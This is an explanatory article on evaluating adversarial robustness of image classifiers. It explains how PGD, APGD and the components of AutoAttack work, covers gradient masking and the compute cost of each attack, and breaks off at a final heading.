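# Comparing defences with a single gradient attack such as APGD: what it saves and what it risks

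## Adversarial attacks and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The standard case involves an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Well-chosen changes to the pixels of a cat photograph, too small for a person to notice, will make an ordinary network label the cat as something else.

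A defence is a model, or a procedure around a model, that aims to keep predictions correct despite such changes. To compare defences, evaluators attack each one and measure its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly. A weak attack makes a weak defence look good, so robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Careful evaluators therefore run several different attacks, usually the four-part ensemble AutoAttack. Many others save computation by running only one, often APGD, a gradient attack that sets its own step size.

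Adversarial attacks are useful for finding rare failures as well as for testing security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for evaluators, that random testing is very unlikely to find such failures. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find one.

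### What the attacker may do

Testing robustness is pointless without a limit on the attacker, who could otherwise swap the cat for a dog. The threat model sets this limit. Carlini and colleagues use the term broadly, for everything an evaluator assumes about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Robustness leaderboards use it only for the set of changes the attacker may make, which is the useful sense here.

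Two such sets dominate the literature. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. An l2 limit applies to the image as a whole, so the square root of the sum of all the squared changes must not exceed ε. Both sets are called balls. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, sets the l-infinity limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight brightness steps in each colour channel. The l2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

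The two limits allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255, which the l-infinity limit allows, gives an l2 size of about 1.74, far over the l2 limit of 0.5. An l2 attacker can change a single number by 0.5, which the l-infinity limit forbids.

The limit on the size of a perturbation is meant to keep an image's true label the same. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected to an earlier benchmark partly because it tested l-infinity limits of 0.5 and more. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into solid grey, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly.

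Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute anything from it. A black-box attacker can only send in inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores for each class or just the final label. Defence research mostly assumes the white-box case, following the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

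An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder in theory. In practice, Carlini and colleagues note, targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted run, because lowering the right class's score and raising a chosen wrong class's score are different searches.

### Projected gradient descent

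Most white-box evaluations rest on some version of projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker needs a loss function L(x, y), a number that grows as the model does worse on image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker which way, and how steeply, the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. PGD moves the image uphill, a little at a time. For an l-infinity limit, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

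xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and sign turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed set back to the nearest allowed value.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 100 and 200, and the attack may change each by at most 8. The first pixel can range from 92 to 108 and the second from 192 to 208. PGD usually starts from a random point in this box, say (105, 197). Let the step size be 4 and the gradient at that point be (0.30, −0.02), so that brightening the first pixel raises the loss quite fast and brightening the second lowers it slightly. PGD multiplies the step size by the signs of the gradient, +1 and −1, and moves to (109, 193). Because 109 is out of bounds, the projection cuts it to 108, and the next step begins at (108, 193). If the gradient held steady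 over that distance, the loss has gone up by 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.98.

The second pixel moved as far as it could, even though its gradient was fifteen times smaller, because an l-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately. Moving one pixel less does not let another move further. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the sign of the gradient gives the direction of steepest ascent under this kind of limit. An l2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

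Evaluators repeat the step many times. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

PGD is also the basis of adversarial training, the most durable defence, in which the developer runs an attack on the training images and trains the network on the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the highest loss an attacker can reach on each image within the threat model, and the outer problem is to find the weights that minimise the average of those losses. PGD approximates the inner maximum.

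Their paper also contains the best early argument for relying on one attack. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD does not find. The conjecture does not cover attacks that don't use gradients.

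### Why the measured number is an upper bound

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under *every* allowed change. There are far too many allowed changes to test them all. Even if pixels could take only whole brightness levels, a limit of 8/255 would allow up to 17 values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, so the number of possible images could have about 3,780 digits.

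It is hard to prove mathematically how robust a network is. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes linear and easy to analyse, but k units can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow and most computer scientists doubt there is one. Approximating the answer is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) contains a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get within a factor of about ln n of the smallest change that fools a network, where n grows with the network's size.

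Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, and exact verification has made real progress, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call it an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark uses networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allows 100 seconds per image. Its vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and are tested against perturbations of at most 1/255. One network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its test problems let the attacker change only one pixel.

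So evaluators attack the model instead. If an attack finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds nothing, the evaluator cannot tell whether no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it, and counts the input as robust either way. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overestimate the true figure on the same inputs, but never underestimate it.

The size of the overestimate is usually unknown, but sometimes a proven lower bound on robust accuracy limits how large it can be. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the model came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. The true value is therefore between 93.32%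 and 93.96%, and the original figure was too high by at least 2.42 percentage points.

### Two attacks are better than one

Every success is conclusive, so we can combine successes from different attacks. For example, we could run two attacks with the same threat model on five test inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack.

| Test input | Attack A | Attack B | A and B together |
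|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 2 | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 3 | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they fool inputs 1, 2 and 4, so the true figure is at most 40%. If input 5 also has an adversarial example that both attacks missed, the true figure is 20%.

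The evaluator has to take the worst result for each input and then average over inputs. Picking the attack with the lowest overall score instead would leave the figure at 60%. Averaging over attacks is worse, because weak attacks raise the figure. Carlini's critique of the earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, includes a case where such an average was misleading. The benchmark highlighted one CIFAR-10 defence for its high average security, although stronger attacks had already shown it to be less robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

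How much the union of attacks adds varies a lot between models. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the most effective single attack often comes very close to the union, and Croce and Hein's results show this on many models. On one CIFAR-10 defence, their best single attack left a robust accuracy of 59.54%, and all four attacks together left 59.53%. On another, the best single attack left 31.19% and the union 29.35%. But this comparison favours the single attack, because it uses whichever attack was strongest on each model, and an evaluator finds out which one that is by running all four.

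### Gradient masking

PGD can increase the loss only if the gradient points in a useful direction. If both entries of the gradient in the two-pixel example had been exactly zero, the image would not have moved, however many steps the attacker took, and the evaluator would have recorded a success for the defence. This is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them because they are zero, noisy or point the wrong way.

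Problems with a model's gradients often show up in attack results. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, something is wrong with the gradients. The same is true if random guessing beats PGD, or if an attack with no limit on the size of the changes still fails on some images.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, within each paper's own threat model. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and its claims held up.

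### Broken defences and a common yardstick

Researchers responded by asking for adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Nearly all defence papers soon reported one. Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of them tested with adaptive attacks, and got past all thirteen with techniques that were already well known. They had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate across the field, but it does show that authors were poor judges of their own defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

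Croce and Hein proposed a fixed set of attacks that need no tuning. They ran it on 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty points for eight of them. Even the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood years of attacks, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

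RobustBench started from a leaderboard of those results and now covers more than 120 models. To show which ideas improve robustness, it measures every model under the same threat model and with the same attacks. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on authors' figures. They generally exclude models with zero gradients, models whose output varies from run to run, and models that solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because no standard evaluation works reliably on these.

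Croce and colleagues wanted the most accurate measurement possible "within a reasonable computational budget", so their standard was a compromise between accuracy and computation. They invite outsiders to attack the listed models with other methods. If an attack brings a model's robust accuracy below AutoAttack's figure, the leaderboard shows the lower number in a separate column. The difference was small for the top model in the 2021 version of the CIFAR-10 table, which had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% as the lowest figure found.

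## How APGD works and why it became a common baseline

PGD requires the evaluator to choose a step size. The attack may not get far from its starting point if the steps are too small, and it keeps overshooting the places where the loss is highest if they are too large. The best value differs from model to model, so an evaluator who tries only one may pick a bad one for the defence being tested and report too high a robust accuracy.

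Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, or APGD, to remove this choice. They also criticised PGD because it does not adjust to the number of iterations left or to whether the loss is still rising. In their tests the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, so a high iteration count was weak evidence of a strong attack. APGD starts with very large steps and shortens them if progress has stalled at set checkpoints, which are spaced further apart when the iteration budget is larger.

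### A step with momentum

Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step from the current image xₜ:

zₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + ηₜ · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

APGD then mixes this step with its previous move:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

Here ηₜ is the step size, which can now change during the run. The last term, called momentum, keeps some of the previous direction, which steadies the attack while its steps are large.

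The starting step size is 2ε, the full width of the range in which a pixel may move. For the two-pixel image from before, with brightness 100 and 200, a limit of 8 and a random start at (105, 197), the step size is now 16, so one step takes a pixel from anywhere in its range to an edge. If the gradient signs are +1 and −1, the step leads to (121, 181), and the projection cuts this back to (108, 192). Momentum does not affect this step because there is no previous move yet.

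Now suppose the sign for the first pixel flips to −1 and the second pixel's sign stays the same. A plain step would take the first pixel from 108 to 92. With momentum, it moves to 108 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 3 = 96.75. The second pixel is at its lower edge and stays there. This one iteration crosses most of the first pixel's range, which would take PGD three steps of size 4.

### When the step gets shorter

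APGD considers shortening its step only at set checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. As a formula, with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22,

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

and checkpoint j falls at iteration pⱼ · N, rounded up, where N is the total number of iterations. For the usual N = 100, the intervals last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations. That puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

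At a checkpoint, the attack halves its step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, the 75% rule requires that at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. But an attack can meet this requirement without making progress. If the loss repeatedly rises for four steps and falls back on the fifth, 80% of the steps raise it, but it never reaches a new high. The other rule catches this case. It cannot apply at the checkpoint right after a halving, so only the 75% rule can halve the step size twice in a row.

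Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. Short steps search only a small neighbourhood, so it makes sense to start them from the best point found.

With a limit of 8 brightness levels, APGD starts with steps of 16 levels. If it halves the step at every checkpoint, the steps are down to an eighth of a level by iteration 93. If the loss keeps climbing, the steps stay long. Croce and Hein describe the shrinking steps as a gradual move from exploring the allowed set to exploiting what the attack has found.

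The code in Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, saves any point that the model misclassifies during the attack, as well as the point with the highest loss. These can be different points. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 45% at one point and a wrong class 50%. The attack has succeeded there, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.80. At another point, the correct class has 30% and no other class has more than 20%, so the model's answer is right even though the loss is higher, at 1.20. An attack that saved only the point with the highest loss would discard the successful one.

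### What the attack maximises

The steps above work with any loss function, and the choice of loss matters a good deal. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and y for the correct class. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is

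CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant c to every logit changes nothing, because the −c from the first term cancels the +c from the second. Multiplying every logit by a positive number a does change the loss:

−a·z_y + log Σⱼ exp(a·zⱼ)

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, which is a problem because multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model gives the same answers. For example, if a model has four classes with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is about 0.149. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces it to roughly 10⁻⁸⁷.

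The gradient shrinks along with the loss:

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ·∇zᵢ

When p_y is almost 1, all the factors multiplying the logit gradients are almost 0. In exact arithmetic this would not matter to an l-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient. But these models usually run in single precision, which cannot represent a number as small as 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient rounds to zero, so large logits alone can cause gradient masking.

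Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images, dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack was useless. APGD's step-size rule cannot fix a zero gradient, but dividing the logits was enough to get a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

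An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein divided a similar difference by another difference of logits and called the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

Here z_π₁ is the largest logit, z_π₃ the third largest, and so on. If we replace every zᵢ by a·zᵢ + c, with a positive, the ranking stays the same. In both the numerator and the denominator, c drops out of the subtraction and leaves a factor a:

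−a·( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( a·( z_π₁ − z_π₃ ) ) = DLR

For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. With logits of 500, 300, 100 and 0 it is −200 / 400, which is again −0.5.

The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and turns positive when it is wrong. It rises when the second-placed class's score gets closer to the correct class's score. Because of the denominator, it also rises when the third-placed class's score drops further below the top score, so the attack tends towards points where one wrong class scores close to the correct one.

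To push the model towards a particular wrong class t, Croce and Hein use a targeted version:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 )

Shifts and rescalings cancel here for the same reason. The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant when t is the third-placed class. With the old one, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the model was right, so the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

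### One name for attacks of very different cost

AutoAttack includes two forms of APGD. APGD-CE is untargeted and maximises cross-entropy in a single run of 100 iterations. APGD-T maximises the targeted DLR loss in nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. APGD-T therefore targets every wrong class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

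Each iteration takes one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. APGD-CE therefore needs about 200 passes per image, and APGD-T needs about 1,800 if all nine of its runs fail.

Other versions widen the range. The documentation of Croce and Hein's *AutoAttack* code (2020) describes a more computationally intensive setting with five restarts of APGD-CE. For models with random components, it describes a setting that averages 20 gradients before every step, a method known as Expectation over Transformation. Torchattacks, by contrast, runs ten iterations by default.

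| Version of APGD | Loss | Runs | Iterations per run | Passes per surviving image, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks default | cross-entropy | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| APGD-CE | cross-entropy | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD-CE with restarts | cross-entropy | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| APGD-T | targeted DLR | 9 | 100 | 1,800 |
| APGD-CE for randomised models | cross-entropy, 20 gradients per step | 1 | 100 | 4,000 |

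On its own, the phrase "we evaluated with APGD" could refer to any of these, and the most demanding takes 200 times as much computation as the least. The evaluations in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) fall between the two, with 40 iterations per run instead of 100.

Even the fuller labels can mislead. "APGD-DLR" may refer to the untargeted loss or the targeted one, and Croce and Hein use it for both. Under an l1 limit, which caps the sum of all the pixel changes, APGD is a different algorithm. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) replaced the usual step with one that changes only some of the pixels. The attack recalculates the number of pixels and the step size after every 4% of its iterations, and sometimes increases the step size again.

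It takes only a few words to specify how APGD was used. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) lists APGD-CE as a separate measure next to AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) names the two forms of APGD in its evaluation and gives the number of gradients averaged per step.

The choice between the two standard forms affects results as well as compute. Across the 49 models without random components in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, APGD-CE alone lowered robust accuracy below the figure in the model's original paper for 21, and APGD-T alone did so for 45. Both the loss and the targets contribute to this difference.

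To isolate the effect of targeting, Croce and Hein ran attacks using the DLR loss with and without target classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 models, in one case by more than 12 percentage points. The targeted attack used nearly twice as many iterations, so targeting may not account for all of the gain. But on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the untargeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on six of nine models, though by less than 1.5 points each time.

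### The 2020 comparison with PGD

Croce and Hein also tested whether the automatic step size helped. They compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, on the 43 deterministic models in their collection that were designed for l-infinity robustness. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. The version of PGD that most often did best used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

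| Loss | Average robust accuracy, best PGD version | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

APGD was the stronger attack with every loss, but its average gain was only 0.84 points with cross-entropy and 1.94 with DLR. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR made a bigger difference, lowering its average by 5.47 points.

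A few models on which cross-entropy fails badly account for much of that larger figure. One of them went from 85.58% to 0.49%, which contributes about two of the 5.47 points. On more ordinary models, the untargeted DLR loss could be slightly worse than cross-entropy. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under APGD was 44.56% with cross-entropy and 46.03% with DLR.

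The number of models on which APGD won may be stronger evidence for it than the averages. On most models, APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions, which an evaluator could identify only by running all six. APGD lost mainly on models where PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that the gradient is a poor guide, and that PGD with huge steps works as a kind of informed random search. On most other models, the same step size was clearly worse than the smaller ones.

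These results are for defences from 2020 and earlier, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) disputes that APGD is still the stronger attack on newer architectures.

### Why evaluators use it on its own

APGD has parameters (0.75, 0.22, 0.03 and a starting step of 2ε), but Croce and Hein fixed them once for all models and datasets and left only the number of iterations open. This is an advantage over PGD for comparing defences. Two papers that report APGD-CE with 100 iterations used the same attack, whereas two that report PGD with 100 iterations may have used quite different step sizes. Researchers testing their own defence also have one less setting to get wrong. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein describe choosing a step size separately for each defence as "known to be error prone".

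APGD's other attraction is its speed. Croce and Hein found it the fastest attack in AutoAttack, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass per iteration. It is also very easy to run alone, because the AutoAttack code has a list of attacks to run, and a user who reduces that list to APGD-CE gets the fastest component with all its standard settings.

APGD has remained a respected attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call it one of the best attacks for l1 and l-infinity limits. They adapted it to look for the smallest change that fools a model, then used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of passes among several attacks according to how much each improved the result. With 4,000 passes per image under an l-infinity limit, the algorithm assigned 3,200 to versions of APGD.

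Fixed settings suit some defences better than others and leave the evaluator little to adjust. The only setting left to choose is the number of iterations, which needs some care. In Croce and Hein's detailed tests on four models, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every number of iterations they tried, but the smallest was 25. With more iterations, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended up higher, because the attack explored for longer.

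For the same reason, stopping a long run early is a poor way to save time. An APGD run planned for 1,000 iterations does not reach its first checkpoint until iteration 220. After 100 iterations its step size is still 2ε, while a run planned for 100 iterations has passed eight checkpoints at which its step size could be reduced.

Very short runs have the opposite problem. With ten iterations, the Torchattacks version reaches its first checkpoint after two steps and then has another after every step. One step that fails to raise the loss is then enough to halve the step size, so the long exploratory phase almost disappears. Croce and Hein got good results from ten iterations in 2021, but with the separate l1 algorithm. Scionis and colleagues gave the main APGD runs in their ensembles 400 to 1,000 passes each, or 200 to 500 iterations.

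## What AutoAttack runs and what each part costs

AutoAttack combines the two forms of APGD with two attacks that search in other ways. It runs all four in a fixed order:

1. APGD-CE, one run of 100 iterations
2. APGD-T, nine runs of 100 iterations, each aimed at a different wrong class
3. FAB-T, also nine targeted runs of 100 iterations
4. Square Attack, one run of up to 5,000 queries

Croce and Hein wanted attacks that fail on different models, and in their 2020 tests at least one of the four always worked well. On one model, APGD-CE was 89 percentage points worse than the best of the four. The largest such gap was about 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB-T and 12 for APGD-T.

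### FAB-T

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), looks for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image. APGD tries to raise the loss while staying inside the allowed set, whereas FAB can leave the set, find a misclassified point outside it and move back towards the original image. In AutoAttack, FAB succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within the limit.

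FAB-T is the targeted version. It looks for the decision boundary between the correct class y and a chosen wrong class t, where the two logits are equal. The boundary is usually curved, but FAB-T approximates the logits as linear near the current point, which makes the boundary flat and its distance easy to compute. Under an l-infinity limit, the estimate is

distance ≈ ( z_y − z_t ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_t‖₁

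where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries.

Suppose the two-pixel image has brightness 100 and 200, the limit is 8, and the correct logit leads the target's by 6. The lead shrinks by 0.4 for each level the first pixel gets brighter and by 0.2 for each level the second gets darker. The estimated distance to the boundary is 6 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 10 levels, so the boundary should be at (110, 190). FAB-T overshoots by 5% to make sure it crosses, and lands on (110.5, 189.5). If the model is wrong there, the attack has found an adversarial example, but its change of 10.5 levels exceeds the limit. FAB-T then moves 10% of the way back towards the original image, to (109.45, 190.55), and uses the gradients there to compute a new flat boundary, which may lead to an adversarial example with a smaller change.

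From the second iteration on, FAB-T also works out where the original image would meet the flat boundary and pulls the next point slightly towards that spot, so the search does not drift away. Three extra forward passes at the end of each run refine the best point.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the top and bottom of FAB's distance formula equally, so FAB avoids the scaling problem that can severely weaken cross-entropy attacks. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network whose developers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. PGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only to 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

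The original, untargeted FAB computes a gradient for every class at each step to find the nearest boundary, which takes too much time and memory on a dataset with a thousand classes. The targeted version, FAB-T, needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits, so the time and memory per run do not depend on the number of classes. Any wrong label still counts as a success, even if it is not the target class.

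FAB-T needs gradients that point in a useful direction. When Croce and Hein ran it alone on a k-winners-take-all network, it did not fool the model on any input. This kind of network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes.

### Square Attack

Square Attack is a black-box attack that needs only the model's scores for each class, not its gradients. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues based it on random search, an old optimisation method that tries a random change and keeps it if it helps.

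Under an l-infinity limit, the attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. It shifts each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full limit ε, at random. It then repeats four steps:

- Choose a square at a random position in the image.
- For each colour channel, choose at random whether to push the whole square up or down to its limit.
- Run the model on the changed image.
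- Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. Otherwise, undo it.

Square Attack stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. It changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, except where that would make the pixel darker than black or brighter than white. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed it this way because they had observed that successful l-infinity attacks usually make changes of this size. They chose square-shaped changes because convolutional networks, which process an image in small square windows, are especially sensitive to them.

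The squares shrink over time, much as APGD's steps do. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, AutoAttack starts with squares 29 pixels wide and ends with squares 4 pixels wide. It uses a schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so it skips the last two reductions.

On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack alone reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for APGD-T and 39.99% for APGD-CE. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, which was still far too high, since Croce and colleagues reached 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one.

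### Only survivors go on

AutoAttack first removes the inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack, which already count against robust accuracy. Each attack then runs only on the inputs that no earlier attack has fooled the model on. This doesn't weaken the evaluation, because an input counts as non-robust once any attack succeeds on it.

Running each attack only on the inputs where earlier attacks failed saves a lot of computation on a weak model. If APGD-CE succeeds on every input, the evaluation ends after the attack that takes the least compute. The saving is much smaller on a strong model, because an input that resists every attack has to go through all four in full, whatever their order.

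AutoAttack reports robust accuracy after each stage, and the figure often hardly moves once APGD-T has finished. FAB-T runs only on the inputs where APGD-T failed, so a small drop at that stage does not show that FAB-T is a weak attack. When Croce and Hein ran each attack separately on one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 60.12% under FAB-T and 59.54% under APGD-T.

### The cost of an input that survives

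Each attack's settings determine how much compute it uses. FAB-T runs for as many iterations as APGD-T, but each iteration includes a second forward pass to check whether the attack has crossed the boundary. With three extra passes at the end, FAB-T takes 303 passes per run, or 2,727 for nine runs. Each Square Attack query takes one forward pass.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total per surviving input |
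|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD-T | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All four | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

APGD-CE makes up about 2% of the total, and Square Attack just over half.

We can turn this into an estimate for a whole test set. Every input gets up to 200 passes from APGD-CE, and the survivors get 9,527 more from the other three attacks. If r is the model's robust accuracy, written as a fraction, the average cost per test input is roughly

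passes ≈ 200 + 9,527 · r

The formula leaves out the computation that APGD-T and the later attacks spend on inputs they eventually fool. This is small for most adversarially trained models, where APGD-CE finds nearly all the adversarial examples that the ensemble finds. Evaluation takes about 200 passes per input for an undefended model with r close to zero, about 4,000 for a model with 40% robust accuracy, and about 6,900 for one with 70%.

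Published pass counts fit the formula well. *Less Is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, tests AutoAttack's components on several networks, including one with 67.8% robust accuracy. On that network, Square Attack should add 0.678 × 5,000 = 3,390 passes per image, and it added 3,393. FAB-T should add 1,849 and added 1,850. For all three adversarially trained models in the experiment, under both l-infinity and l2 limits, the formula's total is within 25 passes of the measured one.

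*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lists forward and backward passes separately for dozens of defences. A CIFAR-10 model with 53.08% robust accuracy is listed at 42.00 forward and 10.40 backward, which fits the formula if the unit is a million passes over 10,000 test images. A model with 65.88% is listed at 51.20 and 12.90. The second model's robust accuracy is 24% higher, and evaluating it takes 22% more passes.

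Which attack takes the most computation depends on the defence. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) names APGD-T as the main bottleneck, which can be true when APGD-T fools most of the inputs it receives and leaves few for the later attacks. On one defence in the 2020 evaluation, APGD-CE left 89.48% robust accuracy and APGD-T left zero, so FAB-T and Square Attack would have had no inputs left to attack. On models that stay robust, Square Attack needs the most passes.

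### Removing one attack at a time

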